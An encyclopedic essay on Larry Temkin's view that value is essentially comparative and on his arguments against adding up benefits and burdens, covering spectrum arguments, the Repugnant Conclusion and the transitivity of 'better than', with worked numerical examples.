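# Essentially Comparative Value and the Rejection of Additive Aggregation

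## Outcomes, betterness and adding up value

Essentially comparative value is a notion in moral philosophy whose main exponent is Larry Temkin of Rutgers University. If value is essentially comparative, how good a state of the world is can depend on which other states it is compared with. Temkin also claims that adding up benefits and burdens does not always identify the better state. Together, the two claims threaten a principle that economists, decision theorists and most philosophers take for granted, namely that if state A is better than state B, and B is better than state C, then A is better than C.

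Temkin usually introduces the subject by asking his audience two questions, both of which appear in *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014), a short article on his 2012 book of the same name. The pain question is whether it would be better for you or someone you love to suffer a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. The torture question is which of two versions of a very long life would be better. In one, the person gets fifteen mosquito bites a month throughout and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill wipes out the memory and no other harm remains. In the other, the person gets sixteen bites a month and no torture.

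Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the shorter, sharper pain, and that over 95 per cent prefer the sixteen bites, however long the life. At the lecture on which the article is based, everyone in an audience of about forty agreed on the pain question, and all but one agreed on the torture question. These are a lecturer's estimates, not the results of a controlled survey, but few readers will find either answer strange. The usual answers conflict, and some terms are needed to state the conflict exactly.

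### The terms

An *outcome* is a whole way things could turn out, and outcomes are what we rank. A world in which fifty people suffer from a severe psychosis is one outcome, and the same world with a million people catching a slight cold instead is another. When a question concerns a single person, as Temkin's two questions do, the outcomes differ only in how that person's life goes.

*Better than*, used without qualification, means better all things considered and from an impartial standpoint. On Temkin's account, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, taking account of everything that matters for that comparison. Other things equal, an outcome in which a lifeboat reaches five strangers is better than one in which it reaches one. This judgement ranks states of affairs and doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Kraut writes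 in his review of *Rethinking the Good* that impartial observers should hope for the better outcome, but whether a particular agent should bring it about depends partly on her relationship to the people in it. Some philosophers doubt that one state of affairs can be simply better than another, as opposed to better for somebody. Kraut, who wrote *Against Absolute Goodness*, sets that dispute aside to examine Temkin's arguments, and most writers on the subject also set it aside.

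*Transitivity* is the principle about A, B and C stated above. Muñoz (2022) gives the example of coffee in *Sources of transitivity*. A hot cup is better than a lukewarm one, and a lukewarm one is better than none, so a hot cup is better than none. He notes that almost every philosopher who discusses the principle endorses it, and that many think it trivial.

A *cycle* is a series in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Similarly, in a league of three teams, A may always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A. (Whether A would then be a better team than B is a further question, though Kraut thinks there is a lot to be said for the idea.) Every cycle violates Transitivity, but one can reject Transitivity without believing in cycles, as Nebel (2018) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. Suppose that A is better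 than B and B is better than C, but A and C are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Transitivity then fails, but there is no cycle because C is not better than A.

Temkin uses the word *ideal* for one respect in which people assess outcomes. His examples include utility (the amount of well-being), equality, justice, freedom and perfection. A world where everybody lives at level 50 is better with respect to equality, but worse with respect to utility, than one where half live at 50 and half at 90. A *dimension* is also a respect of assessment, but it comes with a score. Muñoz, for example, imagines rating the work of three philosophers for depth, elegance and funniness, with a separate number for each. Somebody can care about the ideal of justice without knowing how to put a number on it.

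### The additive picture

*Additive aggregation* means finding how good an outcome is by summing the separate benefits and burdens in it. If an outcome contains n₁ people at level of well-being w₁, n₂ people at level w₂, and so on, its value is

V = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …

If one world has 1,000 people, all at level 80, and another has 2,000 people, all at level 50, the totals are 80,000 and 100,000. On this method the larger world is better, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the smaller world. One can also add the scores for different dimensions of an outcome, so that an outcome with 70 for utility and 20 for equality scores 90 overall.

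For pain, the corresponding sum is intensity times duration, and a larger total is worse. A pain of intensity 10 that lasts two years totals 20, and a pain of intensity 9 that lasts three times as long totals 54. The shorter, more intense pain is therefore better by this measure, and nearly everyone in Temkin's audiences agrees that it is better.

Adding up the pain gives a different answer to the torture question from the one audiences give. If the extra mosquito bite adds one unit of pain a month and torture adds a million, two years of torture add 24 million units, which the extra bites match after two million years. In any longer life, the torture adds less pain and is, on this count, the better option. Different numbers would change how long the life must be, but torture would still come out better in a long enough life, provided that such a life is possible and every bite adds the same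 amount of pain, greater than zero.

Population sums have the same feature. Ten billion people at well-being level 100 have a total of 1,000 billion, slightly less than the total for 1,001 billion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better, other things equal. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, accept results of this kind and give reasons to distrust the contrary intuitions. Temkin calls their position "admirably consistent" but rejects it.

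The additive picture still appeals despite such results, partly because each part counts the same wherever it occurs. A year of pain at intensity 9 adds 9 to the total whether it falls in a happy life or a miserable one, on its own or after fifty years of the same. The value of a change therefore depends only on the change itself. Raising 100 people by 5 points is a gain of 500, whoever they are and however well off everyone else is. This is convenient, and it is morally appealing because nobody's five points count for more than anybody else's.

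The other reason is that if a single number measures how good each outcome is, any two outcomes can be compared. Temkin imagines an outcome with 1,013 units of goodness, or with somewhere between 1,003 and 1,023 units if the facts about goodness are imprecise. The resulting ranking is transitive because "greater than" is transitive among numbers. If an outcome with 1,013 units is better than one with 900, it is also better than any outcome that the second is better than.

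### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

The additive picture had critics long before Temkin. An *organic unity* is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, held that we must not assume the two are equal, and gave the example of being conscious of a beautiful object. On his view, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value, and consciousness does not always add much value either, since people are conscious of many things without anything of great value resulting. But consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the sum of the values of the object and the consciousness.

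Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) gives a simpler example from painting, where an ugly patch of colour can make the whole picture more beautiful. It also discusses malicious pleasure. If one person's suffering has a value of −10 and an onlooker's pleasure in it has a value of +3, the total is −7. On this sum, the onlooker's pleasure makes things better, but to many people the combination seems at least as bad as the suffering alone.

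Defenders of adding up value have replies, which Heathwood presents with some sympathy. Some people think a life whose days get steadily better is better than one whose days get steadily worse, even when the days add up to the same total. Perhaps they are responding to the good effects that improvement and variety usually have, such as preventing boredom. In the case of malicious pleasure, defenders can deny that "being pleased" has any value when the object of the pleasure is left out. On this view, only "being pleased at another's suffering" is specific enough to have a value, and that value may be negative.

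This last reply preserves the sum, but the more of a part's surroundings its description includes, the less it means to hold that a part counts the same wherever it occurs. That claim was half of what made adding attractive. A defender who included all of the surroundings would be treating the entire outcome as one indivisible part, with nothing to add it to.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

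Three questions are distinct: whether the values of an outcome's parts add up, whether an outcome has the same value whatever it is compared with, and whether "better than" is transitive. People tend to conflate them because the additive view implies a yes to all three. If each part has a constant value, the sum is a constant number, and constant numbers are transitively ordered. But a no to one question does not settle the others.

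Adding can fail even when the value of each outcome stays constant. Moore denied that a whole is worth the sum of its parts, but he also held, as Heathwood reports, that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. A rule that scores each outcome by the well-being of its worst-off person has the same structure. A world of three people at 40, 90 and 90 scores 40, and a world of three people at 50 scores 50. These scores are not sums, since the extra well-being of the people at 90 contributes nothing. But each world has the same score whatever it is compared with, and the ranking by score is transitive.

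Value can also vary with the comparison while the ranking remains transitive. Suppose that an outcome loses one point for every point by which its total falls short of the best available alternative. An outcome with a total of 100 then has a value of 100 when the alternative totals 90, but a value of 80 when the alternative totals 120. Yet the outcome with the higher total is still always better, so 120 ranks above 100, 100 above 90, and 120 above 90. Showing that value depends on the comparison would therefore allow for failures of Transitivity, but would not prove that there are any.

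The possibility that philosophers have noticed least is that value is constant but Transitivity fails. Temkin thinks Transitivity fails because the factors relevant to an outcome's value can change from one comparison to the next. Muñoz replies that cycles can arise without any such change if outcomes have scores on several dimensions and the rule for combining the scores is not addition. One such rule is that the better outcome is whichever wins on most dimensions. Muñoz admits that this rule is a poor guide to value because it ignores the size of each win, but it proves that Transitivity can fail while value stays constant. So even if a purported counterexample to Transitivity is a genuine cycle, we cannot tell from the cycle alone whether shifting values or a non-additive rule produced it.

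### How the debate developed

The dispute grew out of population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit presented the Repugnant Conclusion together with a puzzle he named the Mere Addition Paradox. *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, by Rendall, sets up the puzzle with two continents. World A has ten billion very well-off people on one continent. World A+ adds ten billion people on a second continent, who are worse off but have lives worth living, and it seems at least as good as A. If we then redistribute so that people on the first continent lose a little and those on the second gain more, the result seems better than A+, yet many people judge it worse than A. A spectrum argument uses many small steps, each an apparent improvement, to reach an end point that seems worse than the start. Parfit was arguably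 the first to explore such arguments seriously, as Pummer (2018) notes, though he never used them against Transitivity. In *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), Temkin argued that Parfit's puzzles had implications for "better than" that Parfit had not realised. The article prompted Stuart Rachels, then a student at Oxford, to devise the first spectrum argument against Transitivity in his 1993 thesis. Temkin used the same type of argument in a 1996 article, based on Rachels's drafts. Rachels (1998) then published his own version, which rests on the idea that pleasures and pains enormously different in intensity differ in kind. Temkin's book *Rethinking the Good* followed in 2012. For years Temkin had concluded from these arguments that "better than" is not transitive. By 2014 he thought this too strong, and held instead that Transitivity is one of several very plausible premises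 that cannot all be true, and that it is an open question which one to reject.

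## Temkin's principles against adding up benefits and burdens

Some of the premises that clash with Transitivity in Temkin's arguments concern adding up benefits and burdens. A total utilitarian can accept the First Standard View, on which a much larger number or duration can outweigh a slight loss of quality. The Second Standard View and the Disperse Additional Burdens View conflict with total utilitarianism because they allow an outcome to be better even though its total well-being is lower.

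### Benefits that no number can outweigh

According to the Second Standard View, it is better for relatively few people to receive a benefit of "sufficiently" high quality than for virtually any number of similarly situated people to receive one of "sufficiently" low quality. Kraut points out that the principle can equally be put in terms of harms. On that version, severe depression in a few people is worse than a day of feeling down in virtually any number.

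Temkin's main case for the principle is Lollipops for Life, which he restates in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019), an article about foreign aid. In outcome A, countless people live very long and enormously satisfying lives, which include many licks of lollipops, but one innocent person suffers unbearable agony for eighty years and then dies a slow, lonely death. In outcome B, this person has a full, rich life, and everybody else has one lick fewer. Most people think B is better, however many people lose a lick.

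A total utilitarian can agree only up to a point. Let ε be the value of one lick to each person, L the difference that B makes to the innocent person, and N the number of other people. The total in A exceeds the total in B by

Nε − L,

which is positive whenever N is greater than L/ε. If the difference to the innocent person is 1,000,000 units and a lick is worth 0.0001, A is better as soon as there are more than ten billion others. As with the mosquito bites, a smaller value for the lick raises the threshold but cannot remove it. According to the Second Standard View, there is no threshold.

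The principle generalises from judgements like this one, so it cannot do much to support them. Kraut makes this point about the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks the Second Standard View is not really an argument against that conclusion, since part of the view's appeal comes from the conviction that the conclusion must be false. But the principle does give anyone who accepts it the same reason for rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, for preferring B in the lollipop case, and for thinking a few psychoses worse than any number of slight colds.

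In *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical notice of Temkin's book, Voorhoeve (2013) objects that the principle is too vague to imply these verdicts. Without knowing what counts as "sufficiently" low, or which numbers "virtually any number" excludes, nobody can deduce from it that curing one young person of a terminal illness is better than saving any number of people from a headache. He says the claim about the illness and the headaches would have been enough. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't help the total utilitarian, because a single true claim of that form refutes the total view.

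Voorhoeve also doubts that common sense is as firmly on Temkin's side as the lecture audiences suggest. The only relevant study he knows of, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden in 2010, found that a minority of respondents accepted both a limited form of adding and a limited refusal to add. Respondents outside that minority could still reject adding in the lollipop case, so the study does not show that Temkin is wrong about that case, but it is a reason not to treat his audiences as representative of the public.

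### Adding up within one life

Most philosophers who object to adding up benefits and burdens are thinking of trade-offs between people. Many of them appeal to the separateness of persons, an idea John Rawls and Robert Nozick made famous in the 1970s. It can make sense for one person to accept a burden now for a larger benefit later, since the same person gets both. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, as though everyone's gains and losses fell within a single life. Nozick added that when we burden one person to benefit another, no one both bears the burden and is compensated for it.

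This explanation does not rule out adding benefits and burdens within a single life. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a person's overall good was the sum of the good at each moment of her life, and Rawls and Nozick accepted this, perhaps only for the sake of argument. In *Aggregation Within Lives* (2008), Temkin argues that we should reject this view. He thinks the influence of Rawls and Nozick has led many people to misunderstand why and how widely adding fails.

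Temkin has a version of the Second Standard View for a single person. He writes that, in general, it is worse to have an intense pain of significant duration than a much milder pain of virtually any duration, if the intense pain would seriously damage one's life and the milder pain would do little damage. The usual answer to his question about torture and mosquito bites applies this principle.

J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge metaphysician, first considered a matching case for good experiences in *The Nature of Existence* in the 1920s. Temkin compares an incredibly flourishing human life of a million years with an oyster-like existence, which contains hardly any good at any moment but can last as long as we like. He finds that most people firmly believe the human life would be better for the one who lives it, however long the oyster-like existence lasts. Suppose that the flourishing life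 is worth 1,000 units a year and the oyster-like one 0.01 units. The flourishing life then totals a billion units, and the oyster-like existence exceeds that total after 100 billion years, about seven times the present age of the universe. Temkin calls the claim that a long enough oyster-like existence would be better the Single Life Repugnant Conclusion.

The separateness of persons cannot explain why anyone would reject this claim, because each life contains only one person. Temkin suggests that this separateness has led some people to confuse compensation with moral balancing. Compensation depends on whether whoever bears a burden also gets the benefit, while balancing depends on whether the benefit is great enough to make the whole package better. In the torture question, the person who endures two years of torture gets the benefit herself, one fewer mosquito bite every month for the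 rest of her life. Nearly everyone still thinks this benefit is far too small to outweigh the torture.

If Temkin is right, we can't keep Sidgwick's account for individuals and object to adding only across different people. The more general explanation would be that we care about how a benefit or burden affects the life that contains it, and that small effects on a life do not add up to large ones just because there are many of them. The separateness of persons could still be a further reason against adding between people, but it does not settle when adding is legitimate. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, also thinks that it raises questions about the role of aggregation in distributive justice without resolving them, and he defends selective aggregation, in which some sums count and others do not.

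The argument is weakest in its reliance on extremely long lives. On the figures in the previous section, the extra bites in a life of eighty years come to 960 units of pain, against 24 million for the torture, so adding gives the same answer as intuition. The two conflict only in lives that last for millions of years, and Voorhoeve doubts that we can judge those. He draws on David Lewis's view that someone remains the same person only while memories and similar beliefs, values and aims link the stages of her life. On this view, a being with a psychology like ours who lived as long as Methuselah would not be one person throughout, so it is unclear whose interests we should consult. This is a particular problem for the claim about single lives, because if a million-year life is a succession of different people, the oyster case compares benefits across people after all, and separateness might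 explain our reaction to it.

Sidgwick and Temkin also both assume that the value of a life depends on its contents in the same way for everybody. In *Aggregating Personal Value*, Frugé says that most ethicists assume this, but argues that how the good things in a person's life combine into her overall well-being depends on which way of combining them she values. If so, the sum might be the right measure only for people who care about totals, and no single principle about lives could be correct for everybody.

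### Spreading burdens thinly

Temkin put forward the Disperse Additional Burdens View in his 2005 article *A "New" Principle of Aggregation*. According to this view, when burdens come on top of whatever else happens to people, it is generally better for a larger total burden to fall on a vastly larger number of people, so that each person's extra share is "relatively small", than for a smaller total to fall on a few people whose extra burden is substantial.

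Temkin illustrates the principle with hunger. An aid group can give a village farming equipment that relieves the hunger of 1,000 people for fifty years, or it can give 4,000,000 people enough grain for a week. The equipment prevents 2.6 million weeks of hunger and the grain prevents 4 million, but many people still think the equipment does more good. Choosing the equipment leaves 4,000,000 people with one more hungry week each, a burden that makes little difference to how well a life goes. Choosing the grain leaves 1,000 people hungry for fifty years, which makes an enormous difference.

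The principle covers cases that the Second Standard View leaves out. Fifty years of hunger places a larger burden on one person than a week of hunger does, but the two need not differ in quality, since every week may be equally unpleasant. Somebody who thought that agony and missing out on lollipops were different kinds of thing could accept the Second Standard View and still hold that equal weeks of hunger should be added up.

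Voorhoeve gives an example in which he thinks it is a mistake to concentrate benefits. A hundred people are at level 1 on a scale where 0 is as bad as an early death and 100 is a long life in good health. We can raise one of them by 99 points or all of them by 1 point. Temkin's principle favours the large benefit to one person. Every standard consequentialist view favours the small benefit to all. These views include utilitarianism, because 100 points are more than 99, and leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. Voorhoeve agrees with them, though he thinks Temkin puts the opposing case eloquently.

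Repeating the choice makes concentration look worse. If we give everyone the small benefit 99 times, all hundred people reach level 100. If we concentrate the benefit 99 times, on a different person each time, 99 people reach level 100 and one remains at level 1. Concentrating is worse for one person and better for nobody, although it was supposed to be better each time.

### What happens after a thousand dispersals

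The same thing happens with burdens. Suppose there are 1,010 people and we face 1,000 choices. In the first, we can inflict 1,000 days of pain on person 1 or one day of pain on everybody. In the second, we can inflict 1,000 days on person 2 or one more day on everybody, and so on up to person 1,000. All the days of pain are equally unpleasant. Persons 1,001 to 1,010 are never candidates for the large burden.

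Each dispersal causes 1,010 days of pain in total, ten more than concentrating would, but gives no one more than a day. By the Disperse Additional Burdens View, dispersing is therefore better every time. The table shows how many days of pain each person has, depending on how many of the 1,000 choices we settle by dispersing.

| Choices settled by dispersing | Each person spared the large burden | Each person who bears the large burden | Each of the ten others | Total days of pain |
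|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nobody) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000,010 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,005,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | (nobody) | 1,000 | 1,010,000 |

If we always disperse, each of the 1,010 people has 1,000 days of pain. If we always concentrate, 1,000 people have 1,000 days each and the other ten have none. So dispersing is worse for ten people, by 1,000 days each, and equally bad for everyone else.

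The reason is that every dispersal burdens the same people. Each of the first thousand people is spared once, which saves her 999 days (the 1,000 days of the large burden, less the one day she bears when it is dispersed). But she also bears one day for each of the 999 other people who are spared, so she gains nothing overall. The last ten people bear a day every time and are never spared.

The example proves only that three claims are inconsistent. The first is that dispersing makes the outcome better at each of the thousand steps, whatever we do at the others. The second is Transitivity, which implies that if every step is an improvement, always dispersing is better than always concentrating. The third is that an outcome is worse if it is worse for some people and better for nobody. Hardly anyone will reject the third claim, and anyone who accepts it must either deny that dispersing is an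 improvement at every step or give up Transitivity and accept a cycle of 1,001 outcomes.

Temkin's formulation begins with "in general", which allows for exceptions, but it's hard to find a step that should count as one. At every step, one person is spared 999 days of pain and 1,009 others each get one more day. Even at the last step, when everybody else has 999 days of pain and the remaining person has 1,999, sparing her seems as good as sparing anybody before her. A reader's comment on the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) suggests that the moral value of one such choice may depend on how many other such choices people make. That might save a principle about what it is reasonable to do, since it is easier to object to a policy of dispersing burdens a thousand times than to a single dispersal. For a principle about which outcomes are better, however, it means that some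 of the steps are not improvements, and a defender of the principle still has to say which.

In *Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle*, Gustafsson (2015) raises a related problem for principles about right action. T. M. Scanlon holds that it is wrong to save a larger number of people from minor harms instead of saving a smaller number from much more serious ones. Gustafsson describes cases in which anyone who follows this principle must knowingly carry out a sequence of acts that is worse for everyone than another available sequence. The result holds no matter how much worse a harm must be to count as much more serious. In the example with 1,010 people, always dispersing also becomes worse for everyone if each dispersal causes 25 hours of pain instead of 24. Everyone then ends up with almost 1,042 days of pain, which is more than anyone has if we always concentrate.

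### Whether better choices can add up to a worse result

Temkin accepts this consequence of his principle and treats it as a serious practical difficulty. In his example, Uhuru passes a reservoir where a child is drowning. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives straight in, the watch battery will slightly pollute the water on which a million people and the region's animals depend. By the Disperse Additional Burdens View, diving straight in produces the better outcome. But if 30,000 other people do the same for the same reason, the pollution may do more harm than 30,000 cases of brain damage.

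*Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, a reply by Clark and Pummer, assigns numbers to the case. If the brain damage is a burden of 10,000 and the pollution from one battery is a burden of 1 for each of the million people, then 30,000 batteries impose a burden of 30,000 on each person. Every drinker is then three times as badly affected as any of the children would have been, and there are more than thirty times as many drinkers as children.

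Parfit calls such a situation an Each-We Dilemma. Each person does what is best according to some theory, but together they do worse according to the same theory. Temkin uses the idea to interpret the economist Angus Deaton, who argues that large flows of aid make governments in poor countries less responsive to their citizens. Each donation might do more good than harm, because it helps a few people greatly and weakens the government imperceptibly, while all the donations together do more harm than good. Temkin presents this only as a possibility.

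Agreement can solve many familiar dilemmas, but not this one. In Clark and Pummer's example, two people can each do X or do nothing. The result is worth 0 if neither does X, −10 if only one does, and 10 if both do. They may get stuck doing nothing, but once they agree to do X, each is also doing what is best individually. Suppose that a different person makes each of Temkin's thousand choices about pain, and all of them agree to concentrate. According to the Disperse Additional Burdens View, any one of them could then produce a better outcome by breaking the agreement and dispersing. Clark and Pummer show that this is impossible if every outcome has a single degree of goodness determined by its own features, because the group could then choose the best available outcome and no member could improve on it. To keep the Disperse Additional Burdens View, Temkin has to give up fixed degrees of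 goodness, and he is willing to do so.

Clark and Pummer also argue that the principle conflicts with impartiality. On a plausible understanding of impartiality, which they call Anonymity, it makes no difference to the goodness of an outcome which particular person is at which level of well-being. They compare two outcomes for the same ten people:

| Person | Level in A | Level in B | Change from A to B |
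|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| P2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| P3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| P4 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| P5 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| P6 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| P7 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| P8 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| P9 | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| P10 | 10 | 2 | −8 |

The levels run from 1 to 10 in A and from 2 to 11 in B, so each position in B, from worst-off to best-off, is 1 point higher than the same position in A. By Anonymity, B is better. But P10 loses 8 points if B comes about, while each of the others loses only 2 if A comes about, so by the dispersal principle, A is better. Temkin's wording requires the smaller losses to fall on a "vastly larger number" of people, and nine is hardly that compared with one, but the table can be extended. With a thousand people at levels 1 to 1,000 in A, one person would lose 998 points under B and the other 999 would gain 2 points each.

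Temkin could respond that it does matter who is at which level, because losing 998 points is a catastrophe in somebody's life and a change of 2 points is not. This response makes the value of B depend on what P10 would have had in A, but someone who thinks outcomes have fixed values denies that it can.

### The total utilitarian's reply

Total utilitarians reject both principles and add up benefits and burdens. Alastair Norcross stated their position in *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997). On this view, a death is much worse than a headache, but not infinitely worse, so some number of headaches is worse than a death. The same reasoning applies to lollipop licks and to years of oyster-like existence. As long as each one has some value, enough of them have more value than any finite good.

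Utilitarians explain why this sounds wrong by casting doubt on the intuitions. Temkin credits the Oxford utilitarian R. M. Hare with making this strategy famous. He notes that people who are not strict total utilitarians also use it, including the philosopher and economist John Broome in reply to Temkin's own arguments. Clark and Pummer offer such explanations for the reservoir case. We may think that Uhuru ought to dive straight in because a child is drowning in front of her, whether or not that produces the best outcome. We also tend, mistakenly, to ignore small effects on large numbers of people.

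Temkin answers that we care about how well-being is distributed and how the distribution affects people's lives, as well as how much well-being an outcome contains. Few people are willing to accept the utilitarian verdicts in all three of his cases (the Repugnant Conclusion, the oyster-like life and the lollipops), and Temkin thinks this reluctance is justified. His answer is unlikely to move utilitarians, who already know that their view leaves these concerns out. The argument depends on whether our judgements about the cases are more credible than the utilitarian's explanations of those judgements.

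Repetition gives the utilitarian a better argument against the Disperse Additional Burdens View. Someone who counted days of pain would have concentrated the burden at each of the thousand steps, since 1,000 days is less than 1,010, and the outcome would have been better for ten people and worse for nobody. The same argument does little against the judgement about lollipops. If 10,000 innocent people face agony and everyone else gives up a lick for each of them, each other person loses 10,000 licks over a very long life, which is still trivial beside eighty years of agony. A thousand days of pain, by contrast, make up exactly the burden that dispersal was meant to avoid.

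One can also accept Temkin's judgement about the lollipops without accepting either adding or dispersal. Clark and Pummer mention two explanations of this judgement. Perhaps no number of lollipop licks is as good as a flourishing life, or perhaps the well-being of the worst off has special importance for how good an outcome is. Under either explanation, an outcome can have the same value whatever we compare it with.

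## How a spectrum argument produces a cycle

One can reject the total utilitarian's sums without rejecting all aggregation. Suppose we can bring about a remission in one of two groups of cancer patients, and the smaller group has a slightly more serious cancer than the larger one. Temkin holds that if the difference between the cancers is small enough and the larger group is large enough, it is better to treat the larger group. According to the general principle, which he calls the First Standard View, it is in general better for more people to receive a lesser benefit than for fewer to receive a greater one, provided that the difference in numbers is "sufficiently" great and the people's starting positions and benefits do not differ "too" much.

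The same idea applies to pain within one life. In general, Temkin writes, a more intense pain for a shorter time is better than a less intense pain for a longer time, if the intensities are close enough and the durations far enough apart. Each such judgement seems unobjectionable, but a spectrum argument chains many of them together to reach a conclusion that conflicts with the Second Standard View, on which no number or duration can make up for some very large differences in quality.

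### The series of pains

Let E1 be a year of torture, and let each later outcome contain a slightly milder pain for twice as long. E2 is two years of pain a little less intense than torture, E3 is four years of pain a little less intense than that, and so on down to E100, which is barely noticeable discomfort for 2⁹⁹ years. If torture has an intensity of 100 and the intensity falls by 1 at each step, outcome number n has a total (intensity times duration) of

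(101 − n) × 2ⁿ⁻¹.

| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| E2 | 99 | 2 | 198 |
| E3 | 98 | 4 | 392 |
| E4 | 97 | 8 | 776 |
| E10 | 91 | 512 | 46,592 |
| E99 | 2 | 2⁹⁸ | 2⁹⁹ |
| E100 | 1 | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁹⁹ |

At the start of the series, the total pain almost doubles with each step, because intensity falls by only one point out of a hundred while duration doubles. E2 is nearly as intense as E1 and lasts a year longer, so E1 seems clearly better. E2 seems better than E3 for the same reason.

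On these figures the pattern breaks at the last step, where intensity halves and duration doubles, so E99 and E100 have equal totals. Making E100 three times as long as E99 would restore the pattern, and the First Standard View permits this because it only requires that a sufficiently longer duration would be worse. Other series use different multiples. Nebel discusses one by Rachels with 26 outcomes, in which the duration doubles each time and the last outcome is 2²⁵ years (about 34 million) of mild pain. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes another by Rachels in which the duration grows a hundredfold each time and ends at 10⁵⁰ years. A larger multiple makes each step harder to dispute but the final outcome harder to imagine.

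Nebel assumes that the lives in a series are equally long and differ only in the pain they contain. The person might be unconscious for the rest of the time, for example. Otherwise the life in E100 would be vastly longer than the life in E1, which might affect the comparison. He also describes a series for pleasure, which runs from a year of ecstasy to 2²⁵ years of mild pleasure. Each outcome seems better than the one before it, but to many people the first seems better than the last.

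### Four premises that cannot all be true

The argument from the pain series has four premises:

1. The First Standard View: for any pain of any length, a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough.
2. The Second Standard View: a year of torture is worse than barely noticeable discomfort of any length.
3. Small Steps: a finite number of slight reductions in intensity leads from torture to barely noticeable discomfort.
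4. Transitivity: in any chain of outcomes where each is better than the next, the first is better than the last.

The two Standard Views are worded more strictly here than in Temkin's version, which includes "in general". The stricter wording is necessary because a single exception could break the series.

By Small Steps, we can get from torture to barely noticeable discomfort in a series like the one above. By the First Standard View, we can choose the durations so that E1 is better than E2, E2 is better than E3, and so on until E99 is better than E100. By Transitivity, E1 is then better than E3. Since E3 is better than E4, E1 is also better than E4. After 98 applications of Transitivity, we conclude that E1 is better than E100, so a year of torture is better than some period of barely noticeable discomfort. But by the Second Standard View, E100 is better than E1.

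The two results contradict each other because "better than" is asymmetric, meaning that two outcomes cannot each be better than the other in the same context. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, accepts asymmetry without reservation but is open to rejecting Transitivity.

Small Steps requires more than an endless series of ever milder pains, because such a series may never get near a mosquito bite, as Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve pointed out in 2003. The intensities might be 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, halving the distance to 50 each time without ever reaching it, as the runner does in Zeno's paradox. The series from E1 to E100 avoids this problem because the intensity falls by a full point each time, from 100 to 1 in 99 steps.

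### Giving up one premise

Any three of the premises are consistent, since for any three there is a ranking that satisfies them. If we give up the First Standard View, for example, we can hold that every pain with an intensity above 50 is worse than every pain at 50 or below, however long either lasts, and compare totals when both pains are in the same group. This ranking is transitive, and it makes E100 better than E1. But it also makes E51 better than E50, though the intensity drops only from 51 to 50. E51 would still be better if it lasted a trillion times as long as E50.

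Total utilitarians give up the Second Standard View. They rank outcomes by their totals, so E1, with a total of 100, is better than E100, with a total of about 6 × 10²⁹. If we lengthen E100 as described above, every step agrees with the First Standard View and the ranking is transitive, but we must prefer the torture.

Small Steps would be false if pains came in two clusters with nothing in between, say with intensities from 1 to 10 and from 90 to 100. We could then add up pains within each cluster and treat everything in the upper cluster as worse than anything in the lower one, and no slight difference would cross the gap. Unlike the other premises, Small Steps is about which pains are possible, not which outcomes are better. It seems safe, since people suffer headaches, toothaches and broken bones as well as mosquito bites and torture.

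If we reject Transitivity, we can keep both Standard Views by using different rules for different pairs. Suppose that when two intensities differ by 50 or less, the outcome with the smaller total is better, and that when they differ by more than 50, the outcome with the milder pain is better. Every pair then has a single ranking. Each outcome is better than the next (again with E100 lengthened), and E100 is better than E1, so the series is a cycle. The outcomes from E1 to E52 also form a cycle, because E52 has an intensity of 49 and is therefore better than E1.

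Horta suggested that the two Standard Views contradict each other. Temkin replies that they never imply opposite rankings of the same pair, because the First Standard View does not apply to the two ends of the series and the Second does not apply to neighbours. He compares this with the way John can be in love with Mary, and Mary with Tim, without John being in love with Tim. Nobody finds that puzzling, because "is in love with" is not transitive. The Standard Views conflict only if "better than" is transitive, since the rankings of neighbours would then determine how the ends compare.

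Temkin reports that John Broome considers Transitivity true by virtue of the meaning of "better than", and that Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon and Parfit once thought so too. Temkin grants that people may use the words this way. But he is asking which of two outcomes we have most reason, from an impartial standpoint, to rank as more desirable, and he thinks no definition can settle whether such rankings are transitive. Defining "better than" as transitive would not solve the puzzle anyway. If we have most reason to rank E1 above E2, E2 above E3, and so on down to E100, and most reason to rank E100 above E1, our reasons form a cycle whether or not we call the ranking "betterness".

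### The evidence from audiences

Temkin's evidence that people make both judgements is informal. It consists of shows of hands at lectures and his own estimate that over 95 per cent of the people he has asked give the usual answer to each question. He adds, half-jokingly, that the few who answer the pain question differently are being difficult, suspect a trick or haven't fully understood it.

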